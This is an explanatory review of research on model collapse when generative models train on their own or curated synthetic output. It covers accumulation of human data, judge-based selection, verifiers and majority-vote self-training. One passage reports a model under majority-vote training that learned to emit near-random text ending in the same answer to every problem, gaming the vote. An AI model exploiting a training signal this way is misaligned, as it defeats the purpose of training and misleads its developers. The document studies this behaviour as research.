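Rare or difficult material can disappear through filtering as well as by chance. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, studied models that answer mathematical questions about images. In each round the model wrote several solutions per question, and the researchers trained the base model on those that reached the known correct answer. The original questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the correct solutions were for the easiest level and almost none were for the hardest.

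Here the hard examples disappeared because the model usually got them wrong and the filter removed its attempts. The remaining solutions at the hardest level also became 56.5% shorter over five rounds. Taking more samples per question helped at first, but by the fifth round the model with 16 samples scored slightly below the one with four.

Average performance still improved substantially. One model answered 23.7% of the test questions correctly before training and 42.8% after five rounds of eight samples each. Repeating the few successful solutions to hard questions, so that every question had equal weight, raised the final score to 45.7%. This correction needed no human solutions, but it did need an answer key.

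Developers who want to monitor rare material have to decide what to count. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models repeatedly on small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their normal share. Some of the pictures labelled as bags probably came from other categories, because the researchers also altered part of the model output before reusing it.

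A similar check on text could miss the same kind of loss. The share of heating answers labeled "curtains" might stay constant while useful detail, such as how to fit them around a radiator, disappeared. Zhang, Du and Luhan also developed a method for forecasting such losses from separate one-generation tests, without training the whole chain of models. On nine of ten simple two-dimensional models, its estimates of the risk were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. That accuracy may not carry over to language, where it is much less clear what the typical core of a rare category would be.

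Spreading the data across several models may slow the decline as well. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the WikiText-2 training data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among the models again. A single model did best over the first few rounds because it had more data to learn from, but the group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds.

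The benefit persisted when the researchers replaced 10% of the model text with original Wikipedia text in each round. The result suggests that the source of synthetic text matters, as well as the amount. Despite the paper's title, Hodel and West did not test whether the models knew particular facts, and a group of models could have better average perplexity and still lose many rare ones.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by mathematical analysis. In the networks it studies, a model trained only on synthetic data avoids collapse if that data comes from a stable source. Training once on answers from a fixed outside model, as several developers now do, therefore differs from training each model on the previous one's output indefinitely. The fixed model may have gaps, and the new model will inherit some of them, but they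 need not widen with every generation.

### Do human demonstrations hold the knowledge at risk?

Most of these experiments remove all or nearly all of the human text from the fine-tuning data. A developer who drops the demonstrations for a chat assistant removes much less. If the 9,500 human-written examples in Tülu 3's mixture averaged 300 tokens each, they would total fewer than three million tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3. Few rare facts will appear in the demonstrations but not in the pretraining text.

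A demonstration set is also a finite sample of what people might write. If one person in 1,000 would mention the heating grant, a set of 1,000 human answers has the same 37% chance of leaving it out. Keeping those answers preserves the rare material they contain, but it can't supply what the annotators never wrote.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach isolated facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model each question many times with different example prompts. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's most probable answer was always right, maybe known if it was right only some of the time, and unknown if none of the model's answers was ever right.

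They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets from each class and tested it on other questions. The table compares training until performance on held-out questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, with training for 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy when stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
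| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When it learned them, it became worse at questions it could already answer. After 50 passes on unknown facts, it answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a habit of stating things it had no basis for. In mixed training sets, the unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped early, but at that point the model had learned only a small fraction of them.

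Later researchers have looked for the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one study in which the answers to newly learned facts became more likely even in unrelated contexts. In another, models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples in their training data, so changing those answers is a possible remedy. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", 50 passes over the training data no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

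Text from a stronger model also carries this risk, since it too can contain facts that the new model doesn't know. The risk also varies with the kind of fine-tuning. Le's small models learned many invented addresses, but the training text repeated the better-known ones in varied sentences. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only brief answers, so the size of the effect in long conversations is uncertain.

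The results for partly known facts are more favourable to human demonstrations. Training on these facts worked better than training on facts the model had already learned well, largely because it improved the model's performance on other partly known facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) summarises the widely held view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning mainly helps the model to use it. On that view, a human answer can be valuable even when the pretraining data already contains every fact in it. A base model's pretraining data probably includes the fact that thick curtains keep heat in, and the clumsy human paragraph about curtains would teach the model to offer that advice when someone asks about a heating bill.

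Such answers matter less while developers can return to a base model trained on plenty of human text. The pretrained weights restored many rare words in Le's experiment and could restore rare approaches too. If pretraining itself shifts to model-written text, the weights will be able to restore less, and the most important human text to keep will be the pretraining text, which contains far more rare knowledge than any set of demonstrations.

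## How much human text prevents the decline?

Most of the loops described above discard the human text after the first generation. With accumulation, the developer keeps that text, adds each model's output, and trains the next model on the whole pool. The human share shrinks with every generation, but all the human text stays in the training set.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from noisy real examples. It then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If E is the first model's expected squared error, the error after n generations is

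replacement: E · n

accumulation: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each model keeps its predecessor's errors and adds a new one of the same expected size. Under accumulation, the second model is trained on a pool that is half real examples and half examples labeled by the first model. The new noise affects only half of the pool, so it shifts the weights half as far and adds a quarter as much squared error. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the pool and adds a hundredth as much. The total expected squared error stays below π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's, no matter how many batches are added.

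The table gives the error as a multiple of E. The fourth column covers a version of replacement in which each new synthetic set is as large as the accumulated pool would have been.

| Generation | Human share under accumulation | Replacement | Replacement with growing sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 33% | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
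| 100 | 1% | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When the synthetic sets grow, the error rises much more slowly but still has no upper limit, so accumulation's advantage doesn't come only from using more data. The error would have a limit if the sets grew faster, for example with the square of the generation number. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* studies how much data this approach needs.

The first term of the sum never shrinks because nobody adds new real examples. The pool contains no more information about the truth than at the start, and later models can't correct the first model's mistakes. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the same bound to a large family of statistical models, provided the datasets are large.

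Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the first dataset and provides little evidence about human writing.

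The results for pictures of faces were less reassuring, because the image models' average error still rose under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The later models kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

Accumulation should do better than that for the heating grant. If any of the first 1,000 human answers mentions the grant, that answer stays in the pool, so the risk of losing the grant from the training data stays at 37% over ten generations instead of climbing to 84% as it did under replacement. The model may still stop mentioning the grant when it makes up only a tiny part of the pool.

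### Adding new human data

People keep writing while models train, so a realistic training pool also receives new human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case without assuming that anyone can tell which text is human. Their data follow a bell curve in several dimensions, and the first batch comes from the true curve. Each later round adds some samples from the true curve and some from the current model, and the next model takes its mean and spread from the whole pool.

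Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a sum of fractions, one for each round, grows without limit. Each fraction is the expected number of new real samples in that round divided by the size of the whole pool after it.

Suppose the first batch has 1,000 samples and every later round adds 1,000 more, 10% of them real. The sum is

100/2,000 + 100/3,000 + 100/4,000 + … = 0.1 · (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

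The series in brackets grows without limit, although very slowly. With 1% real data, it would be multiplied by 0.01 and still grow without limit, so any fixed share above zero is enough. The share can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. A share of 1/log(t) in round t is enough, but 1/√t is too little.

Model-written samples scatter around the current estimate and, on average, leave it unchanged. Only the new real samples move it towards the true value. In the first round of the example, they make up 5% of the pool and remove 5% of the remaining error on average. The next two rounds remove 3.3% and 2.5%. The corrections keep shrinking, but together they eventually remove all of the original error.

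How long this takes depends on p, the share of real data in each batch. After t rounds, the square of the remaining original error is roughly proportional to 1/t^(2p). Sampling noise, which would be present even if all the data were real, adds a squared error proportional to 1/t. If more than half of each batch is real, the original error shrinks faster than the noise, and the estimates improve at the same rate as with purely real data. If less than half is real, the original error shrinks more slowly than the noise and limits how fast the estimates improve.

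| Model-written share of each batch | Growth of the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

Convergence in the limit can thus help very little over a finite number of rounds. In simulations with 90% model-written data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. When the pool reached a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, the estimate was only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. Someone who could pick out the real samples would recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

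Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reach a similar result for a much wider class of models. They show that the distance from the truth shrinks at least as fast as (1/t)^p, where p is the smaller of the real share and the rate at which the same method learns from clean data. For simple estimates, the clean-data rate is typically one half, so the turning point is again a real share of 50%.

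Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on small photographs. With some real pictures in every batch, later models were always better than the first. But when most of the pictures were model-generated, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest their simple training method may be responsible.

### Results that seem to disagree

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, find that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They consider one round of training, again in linear regression, on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones that follow a slightly different rule. With enough data, the error on real examples is approximately

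σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of weights, n the number of training examples and p the synthetic share. The mismatch c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so a larger dataset eventually stops helping.

"Collapse" in this paper means that the error stops falling, which can happen at a very low level. If the synthetic share p is 1%, the second term is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. With 100 weights and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the first term takes a million examples to fall to the size of the second. If p is 10%, it takes only 10,000. In an experiment with a small language model, synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more data, and Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau to follow.

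The mismatch also depends on how the model's text is produced. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of pretraining on a mixture of rephrased and natural web text can lower the loss faster than natural text alone, while mixtures with newly generated textbook-style passages often did worse. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the mismatch shrinks as the model approaches the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues' main result assumes the mismatch stays fixed, so a share of synthetic text that is harmless in the first analysis limits progress in the second.

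A third answer is that real data should have a weight of about 0.618. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, study loops in which each round combines fresh real data with output from the previous model, and the developer can weight the two separately. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, also develop a weighting method. In the simplest case, with equal amounts of both kinds of data and no older data, let w be the weight on the real part. The long-run error, as a multiple of the error from each round's real data alone, is then

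(w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²)

The error is 1 when w is 1, since the model text then has no influence. It is lowest, at 0.618, when w is also 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Some model text helps because it carries information from earlier real data that the loop has discarded. The error is only slightly worse, at 0.667, when w is 0.5, but it rises to 4.3 when w is 0.1. A w of 0.618 is therefore the best setting for one kind of loop, and going below it doesn't trigger a collapse.

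Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data. They use the Fisher-Rao metric, a measure of distance between distributions that remains informative when there are very many possible outputs. The minimum ratio rises steeply as the rarest output becomes rarer. Assuming perfect training and a model that samples from its own probabilities unchanged, it exceeds two million human examples for every synthetic one when the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

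But under those assumptions, the only force left in their equation is a pull towards the human distribution, so any positive ratio would work. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and in this case it is far too strict.

Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results. Suppose people choose the rarer of two approaches to a problem 10% of the time. By the same equation, if every round uses equal amounts of human and model text, the model's use of the rarer approach settles at about 5%. With 10% human text, it settles at about 1%. Further rounds don't bring it back, because every new batch of model text repeats the distortion. Turgeman and Tirer's result that any fixed share of human text suffices applies to model samples without this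 distortion.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reports that adding one new outside data point in every round of training may be enough to prevent collapse, depending on the model. The paper proves this for exponential families, a class of standard statistical distributions, and says that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. King's College London's press release about the paper, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), goes further and gives the most optimistic figure, claiming that as little as one data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases".

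Jangjoo and colleagues count a loop as collapsed when the model can produce only a few kinds of output. One outside data point per round can prevent collapse without keeping the model close to the truth. Suppose half of all people mention insulation, and each round combines one new human answer with many thousands of model answers. Their formula for the model's long-run parameters implies that the model's rate of mentioning insulation is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%.

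With 100 human answers per round, the rate would usually stay within seven percentage points of 50%. Rare advice needs many more human answers, because with only 100, about half of the time the model would mention the heating grant less than a tenth as often as people do.

The table sets out the assumptions behind these results.

| Work | Human or real data | Does training treat it separately? | What counts as success |
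|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | First set kept, nothing new | No | Average error stays bounded |
| Turgeman and Tirer | New in every round, all kept | No | Estimates converge to the truth |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixed dataset | Not in the main result | More data keeps reducing the error |
| Garg and colleagues | New in every round, older data discarded | Yes | Lowest long-run error |
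| Marchi and colleagues | New in every round, all kept | No | The model stays near a stable distribution |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | New in every round, older data discarded | No | The model keeps some variety |

A developer with an old stock of human demonstrations is closest to the first row. The stock can limit how far later models drift, but it can't make up for anything missing from it. Unlike someone who scrapes the web, the developer usually knows which answers people wrote and can give them extra weight. That knowledge is imperfect, since *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that some crowdworkers' annotations contain model text.

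These findings don't establish a single percentage of human text that prevents the decline. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that developers must choose the amount of synthetic data carefully to stay near the original distribution, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says the safe share depends on the task.

### Are the severe scenarios realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues, who object that nobody deletes the internet between models, also argue that people misread the theorems, because a proof that collapse won't occur above some human share does not show that it will occur below that share. They point out that training sets have been growing, that developers have become better at filtering them, and that leading laboratories have already collected large stores of text from when people wrote most of the internet.

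They expect the human share to fall but don't know whether it will approach zero. If the pool becomes too large to use in full, a developer may train on a sample of it. The loss appeared to level off in experiments that did this, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why.

There is still reason for caution, because nearly all of these results concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects other forms of collapse, including the loss of the distribution's tail. A model could keep its average error within 1.645 times the original and still stop drawing glasses.

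At a temperature of 0.5 and a human share of 10%, Marchi and colleagues' equation implies that the heating grant would go from appearing in one answer in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. A change that small barely affects the average loss. The loss could even improve while the grant disappeared from the answers, because each new model is usually trained with more data and computing power than the last.

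### When human data are not the truth

All of these analyses measure success against the distribution that supplies the human or real data. Marchi and colleagues define human data in a footnote as any data from a fixed external distribution. The mathematics doesn't require the data to be written by people or to be good.

Wang, Niu and Li show that if the real data come from a biased distribution and nobody corrects the bias, the training loop converges to that biased distribution as fast as it would otherwise have converged to the true one.

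As in the earlier SPIN example, a loop that works perfectly could therefore lower the model's success rate to the human one, which is a problem for a developer who wants correct code.

Dohmatob and colleagues' formula can also describe this developer's problem, with the roles of human and synthetic data reversed. They define synthetic data as any training data that deviate from the data used to test the model, so weak human demonstrations can fit the definition if the test rewards correct code. In that case, p is the human share of the training data, and c² measures how far the human answers are from good ones. A human share of 10% would add 1% of c² to the error, and a share of 1% would add 0.01% of c².

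Those figures come from linear regression, and language models may respond differently. The figures also measure only the average harm from weak human answers. To decide whether to keep those answers, the developer would need to know how valuable their unusual approaches are, which can't be derived from a theorem that assumes a single true distribution.

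## Can selecting the best model outputs replace human text?

The loops in the last two sections mostly trained each model on the previous one's unfiltered output. Developers usually sample several answers to each prompt and keep those that a judge scores highest, as NVIDIA did for the Nemotron chat data. If this removes errors before the next model is trained, weak human answers may add little. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, cite experiments in which a filtered set of synthetic examples beat the full human-written dataset. But selection also changes which kinds of answer remain, and over many rounds it can remove good answers along with bad ones.

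### One judge, many rounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when the same judge selects the outputs in every round. Their motivating example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

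Each round of their loop begins with K samples from the current model. The judge picks one, and the probability of picking sample k is

exp(r_k) / [exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)]

where r is the reward. With two samples, this is the usual rule for preference pairs. Many such picks make up the next training set, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model reproduces its distribution exactly.

Write w(y) for exp(r(y)), the weight of answer y. If K is large, the competing samples average out and the update becomes

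new(y) = old(y) · w(y) / W

where W is the average weight of the current model's answers. Answers with above-average weight become more common and the rest become rarer. A small K softens the effect, since one round can't multiply an answer's probability by more than K.

Suppose that 70% of human answers to the heating question recommend insulation, 25% the thermostat and 5% thick curtains, and that the first model has learned these frequencies exactly. The judge gives insulation a weight of 2 and the other two a weight of 1, so it would pick insulation over curtains in two out of three direct comparisons. The average weight is

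W = 0.70 · 2 + 0.25 · 1 + 0.05 · 1 = 1.7

After one round, insulation has 0.70 · 2 / 1.7 = 82.4% of the answers, the thermostat 14.7% and curtains 2.9%. Every further round doubles the ratio of insulation to curtains. The share for curtains falls to 0.2% after five rounds and to about one answer in 14,000 after ten, while the share for insulation approaches 100%. Larger samples protected rare advice from being lost by chance, but they can't help here because the calculation involves no chance.

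Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with a large K, t rounds of this selection loop give the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a penalty weight β of 1/t. Ten rounds therefore sharpen the model as much as one optimal reinforcement learning run with β = 0.1, even though the developer trains only on example answers.

### Why the variance of the reward disappears

In the large-K update, one round raises the average weight from W to W + Var(w)/W, where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. Choosing among answers therefore helps more when their rewards differ more. In the example, the variance is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, so the average rises from 1.7 to 1.7 + 0.21/1.7 = 1.82.

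For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var(w) / w_max

where w_max is the highest possible weight. The average can never exceed w_max, so all the gains together must stay finite, which is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero. The average itself approaches w_max, provided that the first model already gives some probability to answers at or near the top score.

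Answers can still differ when the variance in reward is zero, because the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the answers tied for the top score. If the judge also gave the thermostat a weight of 2, insulation would end at 74% and the thermostat at 26%, and only curtains would vanish. But the tie has to be exact, since with weights of 2 and 1.9, fifty rounds would shift the ratio between the two by a factor of 13.

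The researchers tested the theory on an image model pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equally common classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to generate mostly aeroplanes, as intended.

A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This reward was designed to favour no class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and their proportions still drifted apart. Similarly, a judge of heating advice could change how often the advice mentions curtains by giving higher scores to familiar text, even if it was not designed to favour or penalise curtains.

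### Adding human answers in every round

Ferbach and colleagues then let each training set combine selected samples with samples from a fixed reference distribution, such as human answers. With a human share of h, the update is

new(y) = h · human(y) + (1 − h) · old(y) · w(y) / W

To find where the heating example settles, set new equal to old. If a is the share of insulation, then W = 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a, and

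a = 0.7 · h + (1 − h) · 2a / (1 + a)

For h = 0.1 this simplifies to a² − 0.87a − 0.07 = 0, which gives a = 0.944. The share of curtains, c, must satisfy

c = 0.05 · h + (1 − h) · c / (1 + a)

so c = 0.005 / (1 − 0.9/1.944) = 0.0093, or 0.9%. The same steps give the other rows.

| Human share | Insulation | Thermostat | Curtains | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
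| 1% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 85.5% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 1.86 |
| 100% | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.70 |

A human share of 10% keeps about four-fifths of the possible gain in average weight and stops curtains from disappearing, but they end up less than a fifth as common as among people. Even with a human share of 30%, they end up only half as common as they were originally.

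The human part of the training set also keeps every answer at no less than h times its human frequency, whichever answers the judge selects. With h = 0.1, the heating grant that people mention once in 1,000 answers would still appear at least once in 10,000. This assumes that the human part is large enough to include the grant and that the model learns the mixture exactly.

According to one of the two theorems that cover this loop, the average weight in every later round stays above its starting value. The guaranteed gain can be tiny. In the example with 10% human answers, it is about 0.001, while the average weight actually rises by 0.24.

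The other theorem limits how far the model drifts. If λ is the amount of selected data per unit of human data, then

D(model‖reference) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

This bound applies only if the human share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is half when the judge picks from two samples and three-quarters when it picks from four, as Midjourney's users do. It doesn't cover the heating example, where K is large and the human share is small. The floor does bound the divergence in the other direction for every K, since D(human‖model) can't exceed log(1/h), which is 2.3 when the human share h is 10%.

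In the image experiment with the confidence reward, a mixture with two-thirds real pictures kept the ten classes about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Human-written examples made up only about 1% of Tülu 3's mixture, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the shares of human data that developers of chat models are likely to choose.

The theorems hold equally if the reference distribution is made of samples saved from the first model, rather than human text, and reused in every round, although any gaps in that model's coverage would then persist. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds that mixing in real data isn't enough to protect the training loop if some of the people choosing samples work against users' real preferences.

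### What a verifier adds, and where it leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts or rejects each sample instead of choosing among several. Retraining without a verifier reproduces the current estimate with some added noise, but when a verifier filters the samples, the accepted ones pull the estimate towards the centre of the range that it accepts.

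An invented one-dimensional example shows the consequence. The true value is 10 and the model's first estimate is 9. In each round, the model produces a very large number of samples, scattered around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts samples from 9 to 13, a range centred on 11, and their average becomes the next estimate.

| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
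| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Two rounds of filtering remove most of the error, and later rounds bring all of it back.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. If θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and θ_c the centre of the verifier's accepted range, the expected squared distance between them is at most

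ρ^(2k) · (starting squared distance) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, so the estimate converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but leads to the same place. If θ_c is the truth, the model keeps improving. With a small bias it typically improves and then stalls or gets worse, and with a large bias it may end up worse than it started.

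Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits. Their strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, it kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. The researchers selected images separately for each digit because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the training set.

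The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measured image quality by comparing features of generated and real images, with lower scores indicating better quality. The best filtered loop reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images, whereas retraining without filtering severely degraded quality. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and the weakest verifier made the generator worse.

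A second measure, tracked in separate runs of 50 rounds, was less favourable. This was a loss that is high when the generator assigns low probability to unseen real digits. It fell for 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, ending near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the images. FID kept improving while the loss rose. The digits became sharper, but the generator covered the range of real handwriting less well, probably in part because the verifier rejected unusual digits too often.

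This loop needed human data to succeed. The verifier had seen up to 120 times as many real images as the generator, and filtering passed some of that information to the generator. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved its FID. A developer who discards human text from the training set therefore loses less of the information in it if the judge was trained on plenty of human text.

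The language experiment used human text more directly. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on one-eighth of the news articles and summaries in XSum. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human references. On unseen articles, the word overlap between the model's summaries and the references rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, it fluctuated around its starting value.

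This filter requires a human summary of every article. It also rewards a model for matching XSum's references, including their errors. The score rose partly because the researchers selected and tested summaries by the same kind of overlap with reference summaries.

### Two judges instead of one

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, asked whether more than one judge could preserve variety without any human text. In their loop, one reward function makes each choice with probability q and a second one makes it otherwise. With a large K, the update is

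new(y) = old(y) · [q · w₁(y)/W₁ + (1 − q) · w₂(y)/W₂]

The model can provably keep both high-reward regions indefinitely, provided that each reward clearly favours its own region over the other's and the two rewards together don't favour anything outside these regions. As the separation grows, the regions' shares approach q and 1 − q. In an idealised case, this split also solves a weighted bargaining problem between the two preferences.

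A second judge added to the heating example might give curtains a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. If each judge makes half the choices, insulation and curtains both settle at 50%, and the thermostat disappears, although people suggested it five times as often as curtains. If the second judge makes 40% of the choices, curtains settle at 20%, and if it makes a third or fewer, they disappear. The final shares therefore depend on the judges' weights and how many of the choices each judge makes, and hardly at all on what people originally wrote.

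Falahati and colleagues found a similar dependence in CIFAR-10 images when each reward favoured one class. Their entropy figures correspond to the following effective numbers of classes, out of ten.

| Rewards and how often each one chose | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One reward | 1.0 |
| Two rewards, 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two rewards, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two rewards, 50% each | 3.0 |
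| Five rewards, 20% each | 5.4 |

The researchers also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness, for safety, or by alternating equally between the two. The share of distinct two-word sequences stayed near 0.60 with alternation but was 0.47 to 0.49 with either criterion alone. Alternating also kept both helpfulness and safety scores competitive, whereas selecting for one lowered the other. These results are encouraging for variety of wording, but they don't measure whether uncommon approaches to a problem survived.

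A developer could choose the second reward to protect variety, but someone has to know what is worth protecting. Two rewards that mostly agree also offer little protection. When Falahati and colleagues moved the optima of the two rewards close together in a simple simulation, the model collapsed onto a compromise between them.

### Selection by majority vote

When no outside judge is available, developers sometimes have the model attempt a problem many times and treat its most common final answer as correct. Training then rewards the attempts that reached that answer.

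A vote among a model's answers helps if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts, and each vote uses 31 attempts. If the wrong attempts are scattered over many different answers, the right answer wins nearly every vote. If they all give the same answer, the right one wins only about one vote in eight.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using 32 attempts per problem. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the true answers.

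On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy is optimal under the training objective because attempts that all give the same answer always win the vote. The model trained with the true answers continued to improve.

The results are worse still when most of the model's starting answers are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often as problems get harder. In an experiment from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model was trained on the difficult AIME 2025 competition problems, and its answers moved towards complete agreement while its accuracy fell to zero.

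Variety can shrink while accuracy rises. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote on a standard set of mathematics problems. They then measured how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 16 attempts was.

| Test | One attempt, before → after | Any of 16 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.4% → 75.4% | 89.6% → 86.9% |
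| AIME 2024 | 10.0% → 12.1% | 32.4% → 23.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5% → 6.8% | 30.0% → 28.6% |
| AMC | 39.3% → 42.5% | 75.2% → 75.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 34.4% → 36.5% | 85.6% → 81.4% |

The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it had previously solved only occasionally. The pattern was less consistent for an 8-billion-parameter model, which improved on both measures in several tests.

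Those occasional successes matter because they could correct a wrong majority. In a run on a smaller training set, Zhou and colleagues looked at problems where the majority was wrong. At least one attempt in the minority was right for 45.1% of these problems at step 40, but for 38.3% by step 105. In a matching run that rewarded unusual reasoning and included two other changes to training, the figure rose from 45.3% to 55.5%.

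### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Selection helps most when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, a difference Shafayat and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. If a model solves a programming task in one attempt out of five, good tests can identify that attempt, and the next model trains only on working code. The tests add information that the model did not reliably have. Weak human solutions do little to make such a training set more correct and may make it less so.

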